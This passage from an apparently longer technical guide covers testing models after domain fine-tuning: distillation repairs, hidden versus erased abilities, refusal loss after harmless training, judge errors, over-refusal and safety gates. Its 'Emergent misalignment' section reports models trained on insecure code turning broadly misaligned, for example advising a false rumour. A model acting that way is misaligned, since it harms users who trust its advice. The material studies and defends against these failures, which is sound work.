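| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Thinking Machines made the chat data by having Qwen3-8B answer general prompts from the Tulu 3 collection. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the model's chat abilities less well. Mixing in at least 30% chat data prevented most of the damage, but no proportion kept the full IFEval score, not even chat data alone. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still got worse at following instructions.

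Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to repair the mixed model. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). "On-policy" means that the student is trained on text it generated itself. Here the student was the adapted model and the teacher was the original model.

1. The student writes several responses to each of a batch of Tulu 3 prompts, none of which concerns the company's documents.
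2. The teacher reads each response and calculates, for every token, the probability that it would have chosen that token at that point. It doesn't write a response of its own.
3. Each token receives the reward

   reward = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).

4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

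Suppose the student starts a letter with "Please", a word it gives a probability of 80% and the teacher gives 10%. The reward is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so the student becomes less likely to start that way. If it starts with "Dear", which the student gives 5% and the teacher gives 60%, the reward is about +2.5. When both models give a word the same probability, the reward is zero.

Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is the negative of a KL divergence weighted by the student's probabilities. Training therefore reduces the gap between the models in the contexts that the student's own writing produces. If the student has learned to answer in one curt sentence, the teacher scores that sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses would show the student good responses but never correct the curt one directly.

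### What the recovery proves

The distilled model regained four of the six IFEval points that the mixed model had lost. With a flip rate of 10%, the mixed model would clearly fail a two-point margin. The result for the distilled model would be inconclusive, because its observed two-point loss could reflect a true loss of up to about four points. The experiment doesn't show whether distillation could restore instruction following in the model trained on documents alone, which had lost 40 points.

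The recovery also does not show that the ability to follow instructions survived in the adapted weights, because the student may have relearned it from the teacher. To help separate these two explanations, one could distill the original model into a model that had never learned to follow instructions, and compare how much training each student needed.

The rise in company knowledge from 36% to 41% is better evidence of hidden knowledge. The prompts weren't about the company, and the teacher scored only 18% on the company questions, so neither could have supplied the missing facts. The student must have learned them from the documents and become better at using them. However, the gain could be due to chance. If the test had 200 questions and 15% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain would be 2.7 points.

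### Training a model on its own outputs

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's instruction following even when the training data consists of the model's own responses. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer Tulu 3 prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Gradually reducing the learning rate to zero stopped the decline but didn't restore the score.

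Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation for why training a model on its own outputs can change it. Suppose the model starts an answer with "The" 70% of the time and "A" 30% of the time. With unlimited samples, the training data would have the same proportions and leave the model unchanged. But a batch of ten might contain six answers that start with "The" and four that start with "A", and training on it pulls the model towards 60%. The model then differs slightly from the one that generated the data, so later batches are no longer its own outputs, and the errors can accumulate. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps generating new responses and the teacher stays fixed.

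*InstructReplay* suggests that this kind of sampling error can be small. Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then mixed the answers into the training on new facts. In one version, the adapted model learned to reproduce the sampled tokens. In the other, it learned to match the original model's full probability distribution at each token position, which removes the error from sampling a single token. IFEval scores fell by 4.0 points in the first version and 2.6 in the second. The runs were short and the models small, so these results don't rule out a larger effect in Qwen3-32B.

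Replay worked well in either form. Matching the original model's probabilities reduced the average loss on the five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as before. Training the models on their own sampled answers reduced the loss to 3.1 points. The source of the answers mattered more than the form of replay, since the loss was 7.5 points when the models trained on answers that came with the instruction collection. Matching probabilities only on the answers about new facts hardly helped, and IFEval still fell by 43 points. The general tests resembled the replayed instructions, though, and Shi and colleagues didn't test whether replay protects abilities that the instructions don't cover, such as work with long documents.

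Training a model on its own writing can still damage it. *Denser ≠ Better* studied a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is also given feedback on the student's attempts. The method improved performance in the training domain but increased the risk of drift and even collapse. That teacher is meant to change the student, whereas the Thinking Machines experiment used the fixed original model as the teacher to restore the student's earlier behavior.

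### The argument that fine-tuning hides abilities

The idea that apparent forgetting may be a failure of elicitation predates these experiments. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt rather than erasing its abilities. They found that a different prompt could restore seemingly lost abilities.

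For example, suppose the original model's odds of giving a short legal answer instead of a full explanation are 1 to 4 for some prompt. If legal training multiplies these odds by ten, they become 10 to 4, and the share of short answers rises from 20% to 71%. For a prompt very unlike the training data, with initial odds of 1 to 99, the same change raises the share only from 1% to 9%. On this account, rewording a prompt so that it resembles the training data less should restore the old behaviour.

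Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tried to measure lost ability and lost instruction following separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on six tasks, one after another, and tested it on general questions in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model had to complete a statement such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it had to choose the number of the right option. After all six tasks, accuracy had fallen by 10.2 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.9 points in the knowledge form.

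Jiang and colleagues also looked for the model's internal representation of the instruction. They gave the original model prompts with solved examples, recorded the output of its attention heads (the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another), and selected the ten heads that contributed most to correct answers. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the instruction vector for that task. With no examples in the prompt, adding such a vector to the original model's internal state raised its accuracy on a common-sense test from 24% to 68%. In fine-tuned models, adding the vector restored much of the lost performance. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly adds new behavior that masks old skills rather than erasing them.

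The experiment shows that some of the machinery for a task survived, in one small model and on tasks with short answers. That isn't enough to conclude that nothing was erased.

### Later evidence for both hiding and erasure

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a small model on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. The model learned facts about 100,000 people and how to answer questions about them, then trained on biographies of 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new biographies, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

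To check whether the facts were still in the weights, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. This restored accuracy to nearly 100% in copies taken 150 steps into training on the new people, and to 96% in copies taken at the end. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the facts in the test half, which must have been in the weights throughout.

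Longer training can also erase knowledge. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on instructions for up to ten passes through the data. They then briefly trained each version on web text similar to Llama 2's original training data. Models from the early passes recovered or exceeded their original scores on general knowledge, while those from later passes improved but stayed clearly below the original.

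*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how hiding and erasure combine. In small models trained on invented biographies, learning new facts first shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts became inaccessible, but the differences between their representations survived. Once the models had learned the new facts one by one, the shift partly reversed and recall recovered. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulated and slowly erased it.

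Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text. When it learned random facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When it learned which companies make certain real products, the old facts didn't come back by themselves. But removing the strongest direction from each change to the weights restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is strong evidence that most of the lost knowledge was only hidden, though it comes from only one small model.

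In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found that replaying a model's own text nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models trained close to their capacity. Those models couldn't absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. A sudden drop early in training is therefore more likely to be recoverable than a slow decline over a long run, but a team can't use the size of the drop alone to tell whether the loss is recoverable.

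### Finding the cause

A team can narrow down the cause by running a series of tests, starting with the easiest to run. It should run every test on both models, because a better prompt or scoring program may raise the original model's score too. The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions.

| Test | Original | Adapted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt and scoring program | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
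| Tolerant scoring program | 71% | 64% | 7 points |
| Examples added to the prompt | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Average of eight attempts | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Brief retraining | 74% | 72% | 2 points |

Before any rescoring, someone should read about 100 randomly chosen lost answers beside the original model's responses. This shows whether the adapted model made a mistake, did a different task, was cut off by the length limit or gave the right answer in the wrong form. If 45 of the 100 are right but in the wrong form, the true share among all lost answers is probably between 35% and 55%.

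**The team can rescore the responses with a tolerant parser.** A parser is the part of the scoring program that finds the answer in a response, and a tolerant one might accept the text of an option as well as its letter. The team has to apply it to all the stored responses of both models, because rescoring only the lost answers could only favor the adapted model. In the example, the gap shrinks by five points, which the team can attribute to format. The team should check a sample by hand, because a parser that accepts any number in the text will also credit responses that mention the right number without giving it as the answer.

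**Adding a few solved examples to the prompt** shows the model which task it faces and what an answer should look like. If this narrows the gap, the model still had the ability but didn't use it under the usual prompt. Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting in code models appeared large with a plain chat prompt but much smaller with examples. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), fine-tuning appeared to lower scores by 3.1 points when all models had the same prompt format, but by 1.6 points when each had the format that suited it best.

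If adding examples to the prompt doesn't help, the model may still have the ability. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, adding examples lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 14.7 points. The examples must not contain facts that help with the test questions. In tests of default behaviour, such as truthfulness, examples can bias the result by showing the model how to behave.

Sampling several responses to each question separates an answer that the model has lost from one it now gives less often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) collected eight responses to each question and required more than half to be right. If the original model is right seven times out of eight and the adapted model three times, the adapted model can still produce the answer, but users will usually get a wrong one. On a question with four options, the team should count the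 correct responses rather than check for at least one, because eight random guesses include the right option 90% of the time. Eight failures don't prove that the model has lost the answer, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

A model can recall more facts if it reasons in writing before it answers. Calderon and colleagues tested whether 13 models had stored a fact by giving them the passage that leads up to it in Wikipedia. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. So a model that fails a plain question about a fact may answer correctly if the team supplies the fact's original context or lets the model reason.

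The last test, brief retraining, follows Zheng and colleagues. The team trains copies of both models on half of the questions and tests them on the other half. If the questions cover unrelated facts and the adapted model recovers, the facts were still in its weights. For arithmetic, recovery is weaker evidence, because training on 500 problems can teach the skill itself. Giving the same training to a model that never had the skill shows how much of the improvement could be new learning. The team should discard the retrained copies afterward because they have seen test questions.

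In the example, two points remain unexplained after retraining. That gap could be chance, because the standard error is 1.4 points with only 500 questions left for testing and a flip rate of 10%. If ten points remained, the model would probably have lost some of the knowledge itself, although an untried prompt might still elicit it.

### Choosing a repair

If the problem is format, the team can add training examples in the requested form or change the software that reads the answers. If the model has the ability but doesn't use it, replaying the original model's answers during training or distilling from the original afterwards is more promising than teaching the subject again. Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction for facts. A model that never stored a fact needs more data or a larger size, while one that stored it but can't recall it needs better training in using what it has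 stored. If adaptation erased facts, the team can put them back into the training data, give the model documents to look them up in, or start again from the original model with gentler training.

None of these tests should replace the gate's own score. If a model answers correctly only with five examples in the prompt, and users won't supply those examples, it hasn't passed the gate. If the company decides to add the examples to its product, the gate can include them too, provided that the company tests both models with them.

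A repair can also cause a new loss, so the team has to run the whole suite again afterwards. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) traced a 20.5-point loss in an 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Preference optimization recovered 10.2 points. But the preference data rewarded longer responses, and on a benchmark that requires answers consisting of only a letter, compliance with that format fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after it, and to 10% after preference optimization.

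## Loss of safety after harmless domain training

Domain training can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests even if none of the training examples is harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than before. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists later studies with similar results, including one in which a Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school mathematics.

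Refusing is a learned behaviour, so a model can lose it just as it can lose a language. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the new material or fine-tuning itself caused this loss. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on the Alpaca and Dolly questions, first with the supplied answers and then with answers the model had generated. Training on its own answers did far less damage. This fits the replay experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which models that also trained on their own answers kept most of their general abilities.

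### How much models lose

Later studies disagree about the size of the loss. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) presents a software library, SafeTune, and uses it to compare 16 pairs of model and training domain. Each model made one pass through harmless data with the same LoRA settings. The safety score is the average refusal rate on harmful requests from seven benchmarks. The table shows the change in this score in percentage points.

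| Original model | Refusals before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 pairs. They fell sharply in all four models after training on Dolly's everyday instructions, but changed little in any model after training on mathematics. Training on code left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests but hardly affected Qwen, so a team can't predict the loss from the domain alone. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

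Two models trained for the same field can also differ greatly. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions in ten categories, including covert poisoning, overdose and harmful drug interactions. A judge model marked a response as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even partial or hedged, and as actionable only if it gave concrete guidance that someone could use to do harm.

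| Model | Unsafe | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A medical version of that model | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| UltraMedical, another medical version | 61.2% | 47.5% |

The UltraMedical result depends on which model its developers started from. Li and colleagues list the instruction-trained Llama, but the raw Llama, before instruction training, gave unsafe responses to 59.7% of the questions, almost as many as UltraMedical. If the developers actually started from the raw version, their training made it only slightly less safe. Medical training can also make a model safer. Aloe Beta, a medical model that Li and colleagues list as built on the raw Llama, gave unsafe responses to 23.9% of the questions after training on data that included safety examples.

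The other medical version changed much less, but its rate of 4.8% is still about 53 unsafe responses, compared with 18 from the original. That increase would be significant under McNemar's test regardless of which questions the two models failed on.

In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) paired 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and gave them harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. It found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. Individual pairs could still differ from one another as much as the cases in the table do.

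*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports the smallest changes. The study covered 216 training runs with three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights, using medical, legal or financial data and four training methods. It measured the share of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that each model failed to refuse. TinyLlama refused none of them before training, so its share could not rise. For the other two models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in a Gemma 2 model trained on medical data, from 1.5% (3 requests) to 11.8% (about 24 requests).

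Seth and colleagues found larger losses than Paramkusham, and more training doesn't explain the difference. Both studies used LoRA with the same rank, but Paramkusham trained for three passes instead of one, at ten times the learning rate. Legal training changed the share of unrefused requests by less than two points in Paramkusham's study, but lowered the refusal rate of the Llama models in SafeTune by about 30 points. The studies also used different models, training data and tests. The medical Llama 8B in SafeTune still refused 79.5% of the HarmBench requests when its average over all seven benchmarks had fallen to 56.5%. Testing that model only on HarmBench would have shown much less damage.

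### Different runs and different benchmarks

Small changes in the set-up can change how safe a model looks. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of two models and two datasets five times, changing only the random seed. They tested the resulting models on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, which range from help with crimes to unqualified legal advice. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

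They also tested the same fine-tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7, and its results varied more than the original model's. In one example, a model scolded the user for requesting an insult aimed at Asian students in one run and wrote the insult in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of fulfilled requests for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral. A team should therefore test safety several times at the settings its users will get. If users can change the settings, the test has to include the extremes.

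The sizes of the losses in this experiment may not apply to a typical chat model. Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the raw versions. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it scored safer afterwards. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training. If so, the score reflects both the customer's data and measures the customer can't inspect.

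The choice of benchmark can determine whether a model appears more or less safe after training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training, the model gave fewer harmful responses than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests selected for their plainly harmful intent.

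The model may have become more careful with borderline topics and less careful with plainly harmful ones, but the conflicting results may also be noise. The original model gave harmful responses to only 5.1% of the 1,840 test questions. At that rate, a benchmark of this size would have about two dozen harmful responses, so a few changed responses could affect the result. A team that reports the two benchmarks separately will see the conflict, which an average would hide, and can read the changed responses to find out whether the model now helps with serious crimes.

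### Scoring errors that look like lost safety

The simplest way to score refusals is to search each response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". Paramkusham's program searched the first 600 characters for 24 phrases, but it initially missed many refusals because a Llama 3.2 model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the program matched only straight ones. With the apostrophes corrected, the model left 8.5% of harmful requests unrefused before legal training and 10.2% after. The uncorrected figures were 13.0% and 70.2%.

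All three training seeds showed the false collapse, at 84.0%, 49.0% and 77.5%, so repeating the experiment didn't reveal the error, but reading a few of the responses would have. The revised paper still contains an old conclusion that repeats the withdrawn figures.

A similar fault may affect one of the SafeTune results. The medical Llama that refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests refused only 22.1% on another benchmark, AdvBench. A judge model scored HarmBench, but a program scored AdvBench by checking whether each response began with a known refusal phrase. If medical training taught the model to begin refusals with a phrase like "As a matter of patient safety", the program would count them as compliance. Seth and colleagues don't report how much of the gap comes from the different scoring methods.

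Judge models can mistake harmless replies for unsafe ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion weights on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. The model then answered many of the safety questions with a single letter. A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classified many of these replies as unsafe. The reported rate of harmful responses was 48.7% for the version that was best at science, compared with 27.0% for the original model.

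Counting these replies as safe would also be misleading, because a model that writes only nonsense would pass the safety test. They belong in a separate category, and a high share of them means the safety test hasn't worked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the responses with another language model, since incoherent text tends to have a high perplexity. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the task, so that a model built to choose between options gets multiple-choice safety questions.

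### When the judge's errors change after training

Comparing two models with the same judge removes some of its errors, but only if it makes them equally often for both. Let h be the share of responses that are really harmful, s the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = h × s + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose 5% of each model's responses are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the original model's harmless responses and 8% of the adapted model's, the flagged share rises from 6.4% to 12.1%, although the adapted model is no more harmful. This could happen if training changes the model's style and the judge classifies responses in the new style less accurately.

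In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested for this loss of safety by fine-tuning Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then used Qwen3Guard to classify the model's responses to 291 harmful requests in each of those languages and in Swahili, and its responses to harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The table shows averages over three training seeds.

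| Measure | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on harmful requests, before | 6.9% | 5.2% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Change in that share | +0.9 | +12.7 | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| Change in refusals of harmful requests | −5.3 | −10.3 | −8.1 | −9.3 |
| Change in flagged share on harmless prompts | +3.7 | +5.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 |

A team that tested only English would have seen no significant rise in flagged responses. Flagged responses rose in Korean even when the Korean examples were removed from the training data. Safety tests therefore have to cover every language the product supports, including those missing from the training data.

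The last row suggests that some of the rise came from the guard. If the guard's reaction to the new style explains the whole 5.5-point rise on harmless Korean prompts, subtracting it reduces the rise on harmful requests from 12.7 to 7.2 points. This subtraction is rough because the harmless prompts were written to look unsafe, the adapted model answered more of them, and nobody read those responses. In Chinese, the flagged share rose more on harmless prompts than on harmful requests, so the Chinese result is weak evidence of real harm.

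Human readers give better evidence. Three native Korean speakers from outside the research team read responses from one of the three training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found that harmful responses rose by 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, compared with the guard's figure of 14.1. The loss was therefore real but smaller than the guard's figure. One author had found smaller rises in two earlier readings, from 1 to 5 of 94 responses and from 5 to 11 of 145, neither significant.

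On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the rise in Korean was 21.1 points by the guard's scoring. Two readers found a significant rise and two didn't, so Nikkumbh and colleagues consider the loss likely but not established.

Choosing a different judge isn't an easy solution. On 30 Korean responses labelled by the researchers, Qwen3Guard matched 24 of the labels, and three other judge models matched 18 to 22. With only 30 responses, Qwen3Guard's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

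High overall agreement with human labels can also hide the errors that matter for a regression test. In the medical study by Li and colleagues, the judge agreed with human labels on 91% of 200 responses. That is enough to trust a rise from 1.6% to 61.2%, if the baseline is right. But a rise from 1.6% to 4.8% could come from a small change in how the judge treats the adapted model's style, so someone should read the 35 extra responses that account for it.

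### Whether refusal rates measure safety

A model's refusal rate is an imperfect guide to how much harm it could do, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law over politics. One fine-tuned model replied with a confused remark about the economy, and another model supplied a list of crude insults. The SORRY-Bench judge counted the request as fulfilled in both cases.

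A model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining why a plan is dangerous and where to find help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same models for compliance and for harmful content, and compliance was generally higher. For their smallest Llama model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions during training. In the Tiny Aya experiment, refusals in Swahili fell by 9.3 points, but the share of responses the guard flagged barely changed. The extra responses may have been harmless, or the guard may have missed harmful ones, since its Swahili labels were unreliable.

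In medicine, a bare refusal may itself be a poor response. Someone who asks about a lethal dose may be in danger, and a good response would direct that person to emergency help. Li and colleagues measured what they call safe helpfulness, which requires a response to withhold dangerous details but offer sound medical guidance. The instruction-trained Llama scored 96.2% on this measure. When they put Llama Guard in front of it to block dangerous questions, unsafe responses fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3% because almost every user got the same stock refusal.

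Refusals are still worth counting because they are easy to compare, and a sharp drop is good reason to read the responses. The team also has to count refusals of harmless requests to catch over-refusal.

With both rates, a team can see whether the model has become more permissive in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A standard measure from the study of perception is

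separation = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In English, Tiny Aya originally refused 71.1% of the harmful requests and 9.6% of the harmless ones, a separation of 1.86. After training, it refused 65.8% and 6.4%, a separation of 1.93. It had become more permissive with both kinds of request but could still tell them apart about as well. In Korean, the separation fell from 1.68 to 1.58, which is small enough to be noise.

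A model that becomes more permissive after domain training has still lost safety if it now helps with harmful requests. Repairing this by training the model to refuse more of everything would bring back its old refusals of harmless requests.

### Harmless lookalikes

The separation is easier to interpret when each harmful request is paired with a harmless one that has similar wording. In the Tiny Aya experiment, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so they also differed in topic and difficulty.

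Nakao and Takemoto built matched pairs from 270 harmful instructions, such as telling a robot to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. They had a model rewrite each one as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. The rewrite had to ask for something useful that the robot could do, so it could not just add "do not", because telling a robot not to ignore an alarm doesn't give it a task.

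A team can then score each pair as one item, which the model passes only if it handles the harmful request safely and helps with the harmless one. A model that refuses everything would pass half of the requests if they were scored separately, but it passes none of the pairs.

The harmless partners should include questions that professionals ask. In the medical study, Llama Guard blocked a question about which drugs ease breathing distress in dying patients. Li and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary medical exam questions as a control, and the guard blocked 74 by one count in the paper and 64 by another. Exam questions are probably easier to recognize as harmless than a palliative nurse's question about sedatives, so the over-refusal rate in a hospital could be higher.

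### Hazards specific to the field

General safety benchmarks cover few of the harms that a specialist model is most likely to cause. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. They also tested it with requests to break fair-lending rules and checked whether its responses used protected traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision.

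| Version of the credit model | General refusals | Fair-lending refusals | Responses that used protected traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Repaired | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

All the fair-lending figures are consistent with a test of 24 prompts, so the drop in refusals from 8.3% to zero was probably a drop from two refusals to none, which could easily be chance. The rise in biased responses, from 16 to 23 out of 24, is stronger evidence.

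The original model already refused almost none of the fair-lending requests, so a gate that only required the adapted model to be no worse than the original would have accepted a model that discriminates in two thirds of its responses. For harms like this, a gate needs an absolute limit as well as a margin relative to the original model. The general benchmark also can't replace the domain test. The repaired model refused more general harmful requests than the original but gave biased responses more often.

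Unsafe responses can also be concentrated in one category, which an average over a domain test doesn't show. The instruction-trained Llama gave unsafe responses to only 18 of the medical questions (1.6%), but about 13 of those were in one category of 110 questions, on anaesthesia for illegal organ removal. UltraMedical gave unsafe responses to 92.7% of the questions in that category. Li and colleagues suggest that such requests are hard to recognize because they share much of their vocabulary with legitimate teaching.

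Experts from the field should therefore write part of the safety test. A law firm's test might include requests to hide documents from a court or invent a precedent, and a bank's might include requests to disguise the origin of money. Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one, such as a question about which documents a court can demand.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues recount the 2025 experiment that introduced the term, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned responses to a range of questions unrelated to programming.

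A refusal test can miss this because it contains only requests that a model should refuse. Suppose someone asks how to settle a quarrel with a colleague, and the adapted model recommends spreading a false rumour. Neither a refusal test nor an over-refusal test would record a fault, because the question was harmless and the model was right to answer it.

The experiment used insecure code, which is not harmless data, but a company could train on such code by accident. Its code archive will contain security flaws, and a filter that looks for violent or criminal text is unlikely to find them. The experiment doesn't show whether a small share of ordinary flawed code has the same effect. The company can reduce the risk by scanning its code for known flaws before training.

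To look for emergent misalignment, a team can ask both the original and adapted models several hundred ordinary open-ended questions about personal advice, ethics, other people and AI itself. Reviewers then check the responses for malice, deceit or contempt. If 1% of a model's responses are malicious, 300 independent responses give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The original model provides a baseline, because it may produce an occasional bad response too. The test needs questions from outside the company's field, since the harm may appear on topics unrelated to the training material.

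### Repairs that cause new problems

Teams often try to restore safety by adding safety examples to the training data, but a dataset labelled as safety data can make a model less safe. Paramkusham used the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless behaviour. Most of these responses are helpful answers, and few are refusals. Training Gemma 2 on them alone raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. When Paramkusham mixed them into Gemma's financial training data, the share was 2.0%, 15.0% or 69.5%, depending on the seed.

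Nikkumbh and colleagues got better results with the original model's own refusals. After they added five copies of 47 such refusals to the training data, 6.2% of Korean responses were flagged in two runs, close to the original's 5.2%. However, the model also refused about 15% of harmless English requests, compared with 9.6% for the original. The refusals and the test used different prompts from the same benchmark, so the method might work less well on other kinds of harm.

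Seth and colleagues tried repairs that edit the weights directly. One raised the mathematics-trained Llama's refusal rate from 77.5% to 96.7%, well above the original model's 80.3%. They don't report whether it also refused more harmless requests, so it's unclear whether this is an improvement. At full strength, the same repair left a medical model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and scoring 20.7% on a four-option medical exam, below the 25% expected from guessing. A weaker setting raised the medical model's HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, still short of the original model's 87.0%, and kept its exam score at 50.0%.

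### What a safety gate should contain

A safety gate needs several separate tests, because a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. The original and adapted models should answer every prompt with the same settings, and the adapted model has to write its own responses.

| Test | Content | Reason to block release |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | Harmful requests from at least two benchmarks | Harmful responses exceed the margin on either benchmark |
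| Domain hazards | Requests written with experts and grouped by type of harm | Harmful responses exceed the margin or the absolute limit in any group |
| Harmless lookalikes | A harmless partner for each harmful request | Over-refusal exceeds its margin |
| Languages | The three tests above in every language the product supports | Any limit exceeded in any language |
| Ordinary questions | Open questions outside the field | Reviewers confirm more malicious or deceptive responses than the original gave |

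The judge should sort responses into four groups: refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and unreadable text. If many responses are unreadable, the team has to fix that problem and repeat the safety tests before releasing the model. The same judge should also score the responses to harmless requests, because a rise in flagged responses there may mean that the judge's errors have changed.

People then need to check the judge's results without knowing which model wrote each response, but they don't have to read every response. In the last Korean reading of Tiny Aya, two readers read the responses to all 53 prompts on which the guard had judged the two models differently, and to 97 of the other 238. Each of those 97 counted as 238/97, or about 2.5 prompts, so the result represented all 291. This concentrates the reading on prompts where the models seem to differ but can still reveal harm that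 the guard missed in both.

The margin should apply to the rate of harmful responses and account for how low that rate was before adaptation. A margin of five percentage points would accept a rise from 1.6% to 4.8%, which is three times as many harmful responses. For a product that receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, that means 48 harmful responses instead of 16. For the most severe harms, such as help with poisoning someone, one new harmful response confirmed by a reviewer should be enough to hold the release until the team understands it, because the tests contain too few such requests to show that a single failure is rare.

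If the product filters dangerous requests, the team should test the model both with and without the filter. Testing with the filter shows what users would see, while testing without it shows how the model would respond to requests the filter misses. In the medical study, OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the dangerous questions, so more than half would have reached the model.

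## How teams build and run a regression suite

Amazon Web Services and OpenAI have described how they test models after further training. Both compare the trained model with a baseline, but neither states how much general ability a model may lose before they would block its release.

### What AWS and OpenAI check

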